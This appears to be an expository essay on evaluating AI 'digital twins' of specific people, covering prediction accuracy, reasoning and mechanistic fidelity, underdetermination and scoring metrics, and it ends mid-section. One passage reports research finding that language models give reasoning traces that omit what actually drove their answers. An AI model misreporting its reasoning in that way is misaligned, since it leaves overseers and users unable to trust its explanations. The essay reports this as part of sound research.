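# Behavioral Prediction and Mechanistic Fidelity in AI Models of Specific People

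## What a model of a specific person is and how it can be judged

A digital twin of a person is an AI model that is given data about one real individual and instructed to respond as that individual would. The data may be a long interview, survey answers, a record of past choices or years of public statements. The twin's answer to a new question is then used in place of the person's own. Firms use twins to test products and prices, and social scientists use them to pilot experiments that would be slow or expensive to run on people.

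Kim and Boggust (2026) observe in *What People Almost Did* that researchers judge simulations of people mainly by whether the simulated people do what the real ones did. A simulation can pass that test and still reach its answers in a way that has little to do with how the person decides. This is a serious fault for some uses but harmless for others.

### How a language model becomes a twin

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. They then train it further to answer, by default, as a helpful assistant.

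Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that a program good enough at predicting text must learn to simulate the people and characters in it, and that the AI assistant is one of these characters. Anthropic offers this as a theory and leaves open how much of a model's behavior it explains. If the theory is right, asking a model to answer as a particular person means asking it to simulate a character other than the assistant.

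The most common way to make that request is to put the person's own answers into the prompt, the text given to the model. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the material for more than 2,000 such twins. Participants in the United States answered 500 questions over three rounds, on subjects from personality and politics to financial literacy. The researchers recorded each question, its answer options and the person's choice. They held back the answers to 88 questions for testing and put the rest into the prompt as a plain-text profile. They instructed the model to answer a new survey question as the person in the profile would and to "remain consistent with the persona's previous answers and stated characteristics." They could then compare the model's answers to the 88 questions with the person's own. In a fourth round, they asked the same people those 88 questions again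 to measure how consistent their own answers were.

Interviews can go into the prompt in the same way. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with two-hour conversations in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Builders still have to decide how to present the material. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) modeled public figures from archives of their interviews. It tried prompts containing the person's name alone, a Wikipedia biography, up to 1,000 past answers in chronological order, or the 100 past exchanges that a search found most similar to the new question. The procedure in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) selects only the few survey answers that bear on one kind of decision, such as buying a product at a given price, and adds written rules for how those answers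 should affect the prediction.

None of these methods changes the model's weights. Everything specific to a person is in the prompt, so the same model can act as one person's twin and then another's. For anything the prompt omits, the model has to rely on what it learned about people in general.

The second route, further training or fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They described each experiment in ordinary language and corrected the model only on its predictions of the human responses, so that it learned to predict people's choices rather than the wording of the instructions. A model trained this way learns mostly about people in general. It models a specific participant only to the extent that the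 prompt includes that participant's earlier choices when it predicts the next one.

A model can also be trained directly on one person's records. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes a two-stage method. The first stage teaches the model a task from the records of many users. The second trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on a single user's history while the underlying model stays fixed. Each past record serves as one training example. The history can therefore be longer than any prompt could hold, but each person requires a separate round of training.

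### One person, a group or an invented character

The first work on simulated people modeled populations. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) traces the term "silicon samples" to researchers who gave a model the social and demographic backgrounds of real people and compared the spread of opinions in its responses with that of the matching human groups. Such a simulation can reproduce a group's spread of opinions without correctly predicting the opinions of any individual member.

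A simulation can be accurate about a group and much less accurate about its members. Suppose a hospital offers the same senior post to 100 pharmacists, and 70 decline. A simulation that predicts 70 refusals but assigns them at random gets the group exactly right, yet on average it is right about only 58 individuals (49 who declined and 9 who accepted). A simulation that predicts a refusal from everyone gets the group's refusal rate wrong, at 100 percent instead of 70, but is right about 70 individuals. Neither simulation contains any information that distinguishes one pharmacist from another. A twin has to supply that information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) states that a twin's questionnaire responses should reflect the target individual and not generic expectations about how people usually score.

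*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) points out that a researcher can combine individual twins into any group of interest but cannot break a simulated group down into its members. Combining twins does not cancel errors that all run in the same direction. If all the twins are too willing to move for work, for example, the group result will overstate willingness to move.

A twin also differs from an invented character in that its answers can be checked against a real person's. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a conversational model as keeping a range of characters that fit the text so far, and narrowing the range as the conversation goes on. For a fictional detective, any continuation that suits the story will do. A twin has to match one particular person, but a profile fits other people too, even when it contains hundreds of that person's answers.

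Kinzinger and Hartmann call every twin a lossy representation, because no set of inputs captures a whole person, and they count a twin as successful if its behavior is realistic enough to have come from a similar person. This standard is sensible for market research, where individuals often matter only as members of a segment. But the word "twin" suggests a stricter standard, that the model match the particular person who supplied the data.

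### Four measures and one job offer

Suppose one of the 70 pharmacists who declined is Ruth, who is 44 and has two children at school. The job she turned down is 200 miles from her home and pays more than her current one. A year before the offer, she gave a long interview and filled in a survey about her work, family, money and health. A researcher has since put both into a language model's prompt to create her twin, and now shows the twin the text of the offer.

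*Outcome prediction* is how closely the twin's answers or choices match the person's. If the twin declines, as Ruth did, it has predicted the outcome. One match is weak evidence, because most of the pharmacists declined and a guess would probably have been right. The measure becomes informative over many decisions, and when the twin is compared with a model that has less information about Ruth or none.

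*Out-of-distribution consistency* is whether the match holds for questions, situations or times unlike those in the data about the person. Ruth's interview covered her present job and town. The researcher might ask about a post abroad, a choice among three offers at once, or something unrelated to work, such as whether she would agree to a risky operation. Binz and colleagues similarly tested their model on a familiar task with a new story, a task with an additional option, and a type of problem absent from the training data. Li and colleagues tested consistency over time by building their models from the oldest 80 percent of each public figure's interviews and testing them on the most recent 20 percent.

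The word "consistency" can mislead because it refers here to the match between twin and person, which may require the twin's answer to change. Five years later, with her children grown, Ruth might well accept. A twin that still declined would then be wrong about her, even though its answer was consistent with its data.

An offer from abroad may be unlike anything in Ruth's interview but still resemble thousands of stories in the model's training text. A twin could then predict her response well by drawing on what people in her position usually do, but this would be weak evidence that it had generalized from anything particular to Ruth.

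*Reasoning fidelity* is whether the reasons the twin gives match the reasons the person gives. Ruth tells a friend that her mother, who lives ten minutes away, has started to need help. The twin predicts Ruth's decision correctly but gives a different reason, that the raise would not cover the cost of moving. Behavior alone often doesn't show what reasoning produced it, so the comparison needs a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before or after acting that states what it considered.

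Kim and Boggust propose a closely related measure called representational adequacy. Researchers would keep the scenario, reasoning and action together as one unit and check whether members of the simulated population would give that reasoning in that situation. A twin's reasoning has to match that of one particular person, so if Ruth would not cite the cost of moving, it helps little that many pharmacists would.

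A twin has *mechanistic fidelity* if the process that produces its output resembles the process that produced the person's behavior. Because a language model and a brain are very different, the resemblance has to be at a more abstract level, in which considerations made a difference, how much each one counted, and how they combined. Suppose Ruth refused because of her mother's health, and would have gone had her mother been well. In a twin with mechanistic fidelity, the decision would also depend on her mother's health. The researcher could test this by changing that one fact in the profile and seeing whether the twin now accepts. If it still declines, its original answer was right but for a different reason, perhaps because the profile describes a woman in her forties with children and the model has learned that such people seldom move.

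A test like this is only partial evidence, because it shows which inputs the output depends on but not how the model gets from one to the other. Deng and colleagues present a method that shows which of a person's survey answers enter a prediction and in which direction they push it. They say that this describes the simulator's observable behavior, not its internal computation or a causal process in the respondent's mind.

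### Why reasons and causes can differ

Reasoning fidelity compares Ruth's explanation of why she acted with the twin's, while mechanistic fidelity compares what actually led each to act. The two measures can differ because people and models can both misreport why they acted.

*The importance of pay in employee motivation* (2004), for example, reviews discrepancies between what people say about pay and what they do. Ruth may sincerely name her mother as the reason even if a larger raise would have changed her mind. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) uses the word confabulation for explanations that people believe but that lack a basis in the relevant evidence, typically because they cannot observe what motivated them. In one of her examples, a company director says she chose one candidate over another for his confidence and experience, although the rejected candidate had performed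 just as well and had just as much experience.

What people say about themselves is still worth considering. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* examines choices in which people weigh several features against one another, as Ruth weighed salary against distance and family. It concludes that people know much about how they make such choices, at least in controlled settings. How far to trust a stated reason depends on the kind of decision and on the person.

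The corresponding property of the model is faithfulness, which means that its stated reasoning is what drives its output. A reasoning trace can be fluent and plausible without having driven the output. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes studies in which models justified answers without mentioning the feature of the question that had influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds to that evidence but notes that estimates of how often this happens vary with the scoring method. By contrast, Plunkett (2025) argues in *Self-Interpretability* that language models can describe some of their decision processes accurately and that training improves this ability. Faithfulness therefore needs to be checked for each model and task.

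Both a person's stated reasons and a model's can be wrong. Suppose salary decided the matter for Ruth, although she talks about her mother. One twin also talks about her mother, because the interview covered her mother at length, but its output actually depends on Ruth's age and sex. The two accounts agree, and both are false. A second twin declines because the raise is too small, and its trace gives that reason. Its account doesn't match Ruth's stated reasons, yet its process is much closer to hers. Agreement between reasons is therefore evidence about the process only to the extent that there are grounds for trusting both accounts. Kim and Boggust make the same point about the model's account, arguing that when a trace is unfaithful, a match with human reasoning is a match with a rationalization.

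### When the process has to match

Kim and Boggust accept behavioral fit as the right standard for a simulation used only to predict. For example, a hospital that has sent out 100 job offers needs only accurate predictions to estimate how many posts it will fill. They ask for more than behavioral fit when someone uses the simulation to explain behavior, find out what stands in people's way, or choose between ways of changing that behavior. A recruiter who wants Ruth to reconsider needs to know why she declined in order to choose between offering her more money and letting her work from home three days a week.

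However, the recruiter could show the twin both revised offers and see which one it accepts. If the twin correctly predicts Ruth's response to each, the recruiter doesn't need to know her reasons. The argument for matching the process then depends on a further claim, that a twin that reaches its predictions by a different process from Ruth's will eventually fail on offers unlike those in its data. That claim can be tested, and it might hold for only some kinds of decision.

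In other uses, the reasons matter in themselves. If Ruth let a twin answer recruiters on her behalf, she might object if it refused an offer for reasons she rejects, even if she would have refused too. A researcher studying why pharmacists turn down senior posts can't rely on twins whose reasons are wrong. So for each use of a twin, we need to ask whether a good prediction is enough or whether the process behind it must also match the person's.

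## Why matching behavior does not settle the process behind it

Each week a shopper buys a jar of coffee, always the cheaper of two brands, X and Y. X was cheaper on 95 of her last 100 trips, so a model that always predicts X is right on 95 of them. Then prices change, and X is cheaper on only 10 of the next 100 trips. The shopper still buys the cheaper brand, but the model's accuracy falls to 10 percent.

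A model that compares the two prices and predicts the cheaper brand is right every time, before and after the change. Yet on the original 100 trips, its predictions differed from those of the model that always predicts X only five times. A researcher who tested both models on a few of those trips might easily have seen no difference.

The price-comparing model still doesn't identify the shopper's motive. She may prefer Y but be unable to pay extra for it, or she may think the two coffees taste the same and see no reason to pay more. On her present income, both motives lead to the same purchase at every pair of prices, so even an endless record of her purchases would not show which one she has. A raise could reveal her motive, because she would start buying Y even when it cost more if she preferred it, but would keep buying whichever was cheaper if she tasted no difference.

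Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account of what produced it. How much it matters depends on the decision. A store manager ordering next month's coffee can ignore the shopper's motive as long as her income stays the same. The maker of Y needs to know her motive when deciding whether to advertise Y's taste, because the advertisement would be wasted on someone who already prefers Y but can't afford it.

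### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists describe this gap as the difference between weak and strong equivalence. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for which responses follow which stimuli. It is strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that produces those responses.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) relates the distinction between weak and strong equivalence to the levels of analysis proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. Marr's computational level describes what function a system computes, his algorithmic level describes how the system computes it, and a third level describes the physical machinery. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same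 algorithm. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so showing that two systems compute the same function doesn't show that they use the same algorithm.

The shopper, for example, may look for the yellow sticker that the store puts on the cheaper brand, without ever comparing prices herself. As long as the store places its stickers correctly, she makes the same purchases either way. Timing her choices might show which method she uses, since comparing two prices probably takes longer when they are close, while finding a sticker does not.

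Pylyshyn uses an imaginary box that emits electrical pulses to show why it is risky to infer a process from a pattern of behavior. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after one special sequence. A programmer could easily write a simulation that reproduces this pattern without learning anything about how the box works. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, where a single pulse stands for *e*, a double pulse for *i* and the special sequence for *c*. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*." If the box transmitted German instead, the pattern would disappear, even though nothing inside the box had changed.

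Behavior can still reveal something about process if researchers record more than final answers. Pylyshyn describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorized a few letters, then saw another letter and pressed a button to show whether it was in the set. Many procedures would give the right answer, but response times rose steadily with each letter added to the set, which suggests that people checked the letters one at a time. The increase per letter was the same whether or not the second letter was in the set, so people apparently searched the whole set even after finding a match. If they had stopped at a match, each added letter would have added about twice as much time when the second letter was absent, because a search for a letter that is present ends, on average, about halfway through.

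Response times can also mislead. When people imagine a map and shift their attention from one place on it to another, they take longer if the places are far apart. Many researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in space. But when Pylyshyn and his colleagues asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and on at another, the distance made no difference. He argues that the earlier delay arose because people knew what scanning a real map is like and reproduced it in imagination. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is more skeptical, arguing that neither response times nor verbal reports can decide between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state.

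A language model's speed depends on its hardware and on how much text it writes, so comparing its response times with a person's would reveal little. With a twin, researchers can still change the task or the information, as Pylyshyn did with the map and the box, and see whether the pattern of responses changes as it should.

Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too strict for comparing a brain with a language model, because the two are unlikely to run the same algorithm and don't need to. They propose an intermediate standard based on seven features of problem solving, including trying and revising, tolerating uncertainty, and deciding which problems are worth pursuing. By this standard, they judge Centaur, the model fine-tuned on choices from 160 experiments, at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that even a correlation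 between a model's internal states and brain activity does not establish a shared mechanism.

The seven features describe how people in general solve problems, so a twin could have all of them and still reason differently from Ruth, the pharmacist who turned down a distant job. Mechanistic fidelity to her also requires more than matching outputs but less than matching algorithms, and what the twin matches has to be specific to her.

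### A machine that answers as Aunt Bertha

Pylyshyn's methods rely on finding some behavior that differs between two processes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine whose answers would never reveal how it produces them. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they choose ones that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

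Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The machine has that capacity, but he concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

Block's objection to calling the machine intelligent is that its processing is too poor to count as thinking at all, not that it works differently from people. In his example, Martians behave as we do but process information differently, and he would count them as intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing requires.

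For AI models of specific people, it is enough to draw the weaker conclusion that matching a person's behavior does not require matching the process behind it. Block suggests that the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The machine would then match her in every conversation, including those that never take place, while doing nothing that resembles her thinking. It would be ideal for predicting her replies, but examining how it works would not explain why she gave them.

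Nobody could build a digital twin that looks up every answer in a complete list. If each turn allowed only 1,000 possible sentences, a 20-turn conversation could go 10<sup>60</sup> ways. A real twin has to generate its answers from something far smaller, so it needs rules or patterns that apply to many questions. Accurate answers to a wide variety of questions are therefore some evidence about those patterns, even though more than one set of patterns could produce the same answers.

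### Reasons that leave no mark on behavior

Everyday descriptions of behavior assume something about its causes. Block points out that the same arm movements might be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause. Kim and Boggust make a related point about simulations and describe three ways a record of behavior can hide the reasoning behind it.

In some cases, which Kim and Boggust call *missing actions*, there is no action to record. One person thinks about joining a protest but stays home for fear that an employer will retaliate. A neighbor never considers going. Both leave the same record, although only the first person would have gone if the job had been safe.

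*Ambiguous actions* are visible but have more than one possible explanation. Two pregnant women may both miss an automated health call, one because she shares a phone with her household and the other because she distrusts the caller. A health service would need a different remedy for each. Similar reasoning can also lead to different actions. Fears about privacy lead some teenagers to withdraw from social media and others to overshare. A twin could therefore correctly identify a person's reasons and still predict the wrong choice.

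The third problem, *shifting composition*, arises when a group's behavior stays constant while the reasons behind it change. Suppose 70 of 100 pharmacists decline a senior post this year, 50 because of family and 20 because of pay. Next year 70 decline again, but 20 because of family and 50 because of pay. A simulation that reproduces the refusal rate predicts the group's behavior correctly in both years, but an employer who relied on the first year's reasons would offer the wrong incentive in the second. One person's reasons can also change over time, as they would if Ruth declined a second offer for a new reason.

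As a remedy, Kim and Boggust propose representational adequacy, which requires a simulation to match people's reasoning as well as their actions. They define it relative to a particular claim, so a simulation needs to preserve only the distinctions between reasons on which that claim depends. For example, a simulation of teenagers might be adequate for studying whether fear of screenshots stops them from posting, but not for studying addiction to the platform.

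To check adequacy, Kim and Boggust would ask members of the population whether they recognize the reasoning, compare it with existing research on the setting, and see whether the simulation assigns each kind of reasoning to the right people. For a twin, one could similarly ask Ruth whether she recognizes the reasoning as hers. Kim and Boggust acknowledge that all this evidence is imperfect. People may report reasons that sound acceptable, and requiring strict agreement with past research would rule out anything new.

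They offer no measurements and treat the choice of method as an open problem. One method they suggest is to edit a single reason in a model's trace and see whether its action changes accordingly. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) gives an early indication of the gap between matching a person's behavior and reproducing the process behind it. When language models imitated individual scholars from their past work, human judges put at least 89 percent of the outputs in categories that amount to imitating behavior.

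### Goals and errors

Suppose a researcher knew what Ruth would do in every situation she could ever face. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this would still not reveal what she wants, because any action can come from pursuing one goal well or a different goal badly.

The argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer goals from behavior, and uses three mathematical objects. The *policy*, π, specifies which action a person takes in each situation. The *reward function*, *R*, specifies how much she values each action in each situation. The *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain her behavior if *p*(*R*) = π.

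Every reward function *R* can explain every policy π, because *R* can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. Such an explanation is absurd, and the natural response is to use Occam's razor to choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function.

This turns out not to help. Any pair that explains the behavior contains enough information to generate the policy, because one only has to apply *p* to *R*. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can produce several absurd pairs by adding very little:

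- The person values nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She values whatever she in fact does, and her planner always picks the most rewarding action.
- She disvalues whatever she in fact does, and her planner always picks the least rewarding action.

All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that every sensible explanation has an equally accurate opposite, which reverses both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner treats −*R* as it used to treat *R*. The behavior stays the same and the program is barely longer. By this measure, the explanation that a shopper wants to save money and succeeds is almost exactly as simple as the explanation that she wants to waste money and always fails.

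The proofs assume a programming language that can express these reversals briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that sensible explanations are *more* complex than absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd ones. They present this as a conjecture, based on the number and irregularity of human biases, and the result about reversed goals does not depend on it.

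People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a reasonable mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that no amount of observation could supply them. Asking Ruth about her goals doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are also behavior, and a researcher still has to assume how they relate to what she wants.

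A language model may have learned many such assumptions from human writing, which would give it an advantage over a method that works from choices alone. But suppose Ruth's twin reports that she declined the job because she overestimated the cost of moving, which would make her refusal an error. Her choices are equally consistent with wanting to stay, so the twin's explanation depends on the model's assumptions about people.

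This ambiguity doesn't make the twin's predictions less accurate, since the theorem assumes perfect prediction. It becomes serious when someone uses the twin to act for Ruth. A twin that accepts the job on her behalf corrects a mistake if she misjudged the cost, but overrides her wishes if she didn't.

### What success under changed conditions implies

In practice, a researcher sees Ruth in only some situations and wants to know what she would do in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a version of this problem for AI systems. They assume that the system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, and that this model is right about the effects of the system's decisions in its familiar environment.

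Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. They construct two internal models that agree on everything observable in ordinary patients, including how often each outcome occurs with each level of blood pressure. They then suppose that the AI has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The table, calculated from their equations, gives the share of these patients for whom each internal model predicts a good outcome.

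| | Ordinary patients, A | Ordinary patients, B | Blood pressure fixed, A | Blood pressure fixed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One internal model | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| The alternative | 60% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Either internal model leads the AI to choose A with ordinary patients, but with the new patients one leads it to choose A and the other B. An observer who had watched the AI only with ordinary patients could not tell which choice to expect with the new ones.

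Behavior does narrow the possibilities. In this example, the data imply that A's expected advantage over B among the new patients is between −40 and +80 percentage points. Because that range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice. The uncertainty tends to shrink when the new condition was already common in the data. If Ruth's decisions work in a similar way, her record should better predict how she would respond to another distant job than how she would respond if her mother moved into her home.

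Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each effect given its causes. In their setting, the agent knows what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions.

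A simplified example shows how the proof works. A woman decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth carrying only if the chance of rain exceeds one half. An experimenter can make it rain on some fraction of days, chosen at random, and tells her the fraction. If she decides well and starts to carry the umbrella when the fraction reaches one third, the overall chance of rain at that point must be one half. If *r* is the natural chance of rain, then 1/3 + (2/3)*r* = 1/2, so *r* = 1/4. Her switching point reveals a probability that she never stated. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to reconstruct the whole causal model, including variables the agent can't observe.

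Their theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the things that determine how well it turns out. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition, because it doesn't affect the rain.
- Some change in the environment would change the best decision.
- The agent does well under every *local intervention*, a change made to one variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such changes.
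- The observer knows how to score the agent's decisions.

If the agent always makes the best decision, the reconstruction is exact, except in a few finely balanced environments. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction contains errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may omit weak causal links. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals over many steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that result to agents that see only part of their environment.

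Applying Richens and Everitt's theorem to a digital twin is an inference, because they did not write about twins. Here the twin is the agent, its prediction of Ruth's choice is the decision, accuracy is the score, and Ruth and her circumstances are the environment. The twin's prediction doesn't affect what she does, provided nobody acts on it or shows it to her. We also have to assume that her choices come from a stable set of causes that could in principle vary separately, including causes inside her, such as how much she worries about her mother. The twin must also predict nearly as well as possible under every change to those causes. If all this holds, the twin must have learned approximately what causes Ruth's choices.

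Ordinary tests of accuracy fall far short of this requirement. For example, when Toubia and colleagues held back people's answers to 88 survey questions, they varied the questions but not the people's lives. A high score on such a test doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

The theorem also implies that a twin without an approximate causal model of Ruth will predict badly under some change. This partly supports the claim that a twin with the wrong process will eventually fail. But the theorem doesn't identify the change or show that it will ever occur. A recruiter who wants to know only how Ruth would respond to slightly higher salaries might never encounter such a change.

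A twin could meet every condition without working through the causes step by step. Richens and Everitt prove only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. A huge table of correct predictions, like the one in Aunt Bertha's machine, would satisfy the theorem too. Success under many changes would therefore show that the twin's output depends on the right considerations, but not how the twin combines them.

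The theorem is also consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Richens and Everitt assume that the observer already knows the agent's goal. That assumption is reasonable for a twin whose task is to predict accurately. A causal model recovered from the twin might show that a much larger raise would change Ruth's mind, but it would not show whether her indifference to a smaller raise reflects her values or a mistake.

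### The case for prediction

Demanding the right process is also risky, because a plausible account of someone's mind may predict nothing. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychology's focus on explanation has produced many intricate theories of mental mechanisms with little ability to predict behavior. A flexible theory can fit one set of results closely by also fitting the noise in them, and then fail on new data. They recommend that psychologists test models on data that wasn't used to build them, as is common in machine learning. For twins, this means that a convincing account of Ruth's reasons deserves little trust if it predicts her next decision no better than a simpler account does.

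The economist Milton Friedman went further in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that scientists should judge a theory by its predictions about the events it is meant to cover, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. An expert billiard player makes shots *as if* he could calculate the paths of the balls, so a theory that uses those calculations can predict his shots well even though he never does the mathematics. By Friedman's standard, a model that compares prices is a good theory of the shopper even if she only looks for yellow stickers.

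Bellot and colleagues start from a similar idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and describing it this way helps us predict what it will do. Their medical example shows that two "as if" descriptions can fit all past behavior equally well and still disagree about a new case. A defender of Friedman can reply that observing the new case would settle which description is better. But someone who has to decide before then needs another reason to prefer one, which evidence about the process can provide.

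There is a similar debate about vision models. Neural networks can recognize objects in photographs about as well as people can, and their internal activity predicts some brain activity. Bowers and colleagues argue that neither fact shows that the networks see as people do. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Mayo, 2026) describes an experiment that supports their argument. People and networks both learned to classify objects made of several parts well. The experimenters then rearranged the same parts, for example by moving one from above another to below it. People put the rearranged object in a different category, but the networks did not, apparently because they had relied on the parts alone.

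Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the test had little chance of showing that the claim was false. Testing the coffee model only on trips when X was cheaper therefore gives poor evidence that it compares prices, because a model that ignores prices would pass just as easily.

Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), in *Going after the bigger picture*, agree that predictive power alone doesn't make a good model of the mind, but they call it a necessary condition and a good place to start. They point out that researchers have run controlled experiments on neural networks from early on, including one of their own that varied an object's shape separately from its category. They also defend the size and flexibility of these networks. Simpler models may explain one phenomenon elegantly, but each covers a narrow area. A neural network has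 to process a real image from start to finish, and its failures show researchers what to improve. Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, expects the dispute to encourage work that combines explanation and prediction.

The same argument applies to twins built from language models. A hand-written model of how Ruth weighs salary against distance might be easy to understand, but it could not respond to a job advertisement in her employer's own words or to a question about her health. A language model can attempt both, and researchers can then test it by changing the circumstances one at a time.

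However, data from one person limit what such tests can show. Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan (2023) argue in *Statistical prediction alone cannot identify good models of behavior* that prediction and explanation inevitably diverge when researchers fit large models with few theoretical commitments to small samples of highly variable behavior. A twin's data fit that description because they come from one person, who may answer the same question differently on different days. If Ruth repeats only 80 percent of her answers a month later, two twins that agree with her later answers equally often may still work quite differently, and some of their apparent errors will be her changes of mind.

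## How prediction accuracy is scored for one person

Suppose Ruth rates ten statements about her work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and her twin rates the same ten. Researchers can combine those twenty ratings into a single accuracy score in several ways, and the same twin can score well by one method and badly by another.

### Matches and distances

*Exact match* is the share of questions on which the twin picks the same option as the person:

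exact match = number of identical answers ÷ number of questions

Park and colleagues used exact match for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, because many of its questions offer categories instead of a scale. Exact match gives no credit for a near miss, so if Ruth answers 5, a twin that answers 4 scores no better than one that answers 1.

For ratings, researchers usually prefer a score that takes account of distance. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies on people from the Twin-2K-500 sample and their twins. They defined accuracy as one minus the mean absolute error divided by the range of the scale:

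accuracy = 1 − (mean of |*y* − *x*|) ÷ (highest option − lowest option)

Here *x* is the person's answer and *y* is the twin's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent. On a yes-or-no question, this score is the same as exact match, because any wrong answer is off by the full range.

A program can score above zero on both measures without using any information about the person. If people chose each option on a 1–5 scale equally often, a program that always answered 3 would have an exact match of 20 percent and an accuracy of 70 percent. Across the questions that Peng and colleagues asked, random answers were 63 percent accurate.

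### Allowing for inconsistency and luck

Because people don't always repeat their own answers, *normalized accuracy* divides the twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ person's test-retest consistency

If Ruth repeats 80 percent of her answers a month later and her twin matches 72 percent of them, the twin's normalized accuracy is 90 percent.

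A twin's normalized accuracy can exceed 100 percent, so it is not a share of the best possible score. Suppose a man has an 80 percent chance of saying yes each time he is asked a certain question. He gives the same answer twice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always says yes matches him 80 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 118 percent (0.80 / 0.68).

Normalizing also does not correct for questions that are easy to guess. On 150 General Social Survey questions, Park and colleagues found that random guesses matched 35 percent of people's answers, the most common answer to each question matched 59.3 percent, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. A program that always gave the most common answer would have a normalized accuracy of 75 percent (59.3 divided by 79.5) without using any information about the individual.

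*Chance-corrected accuracy* subtracts what a guess would have earned:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Replacing the 1 with the test-retest figure also adjusts for inconsistency in people's own answers. With this change, the program that gives everyone the most common answer scores 55 percent if "chance" means random guessing, and zero if it means always choosing the most common answer. A chance-corrected score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which definition they used.

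### Identical twins of different people

Two people, A and B, each rate two statements from 1 to 5. A answers 5 and 1, and B answers 5 and 3. Each person's AI twin answers 5 and 2. The errors for each person are 0 and 1, which average 0.5 on a scale with a range of 4, so accuracy is 87.5 percent. But the twins' answers are identical, so they don't show how A and B differ.

A correlation may seem a better test. It measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (in opposite directions):

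*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages of the two sets. The correlation measures different things about a twin depending on which answers go into those sets.

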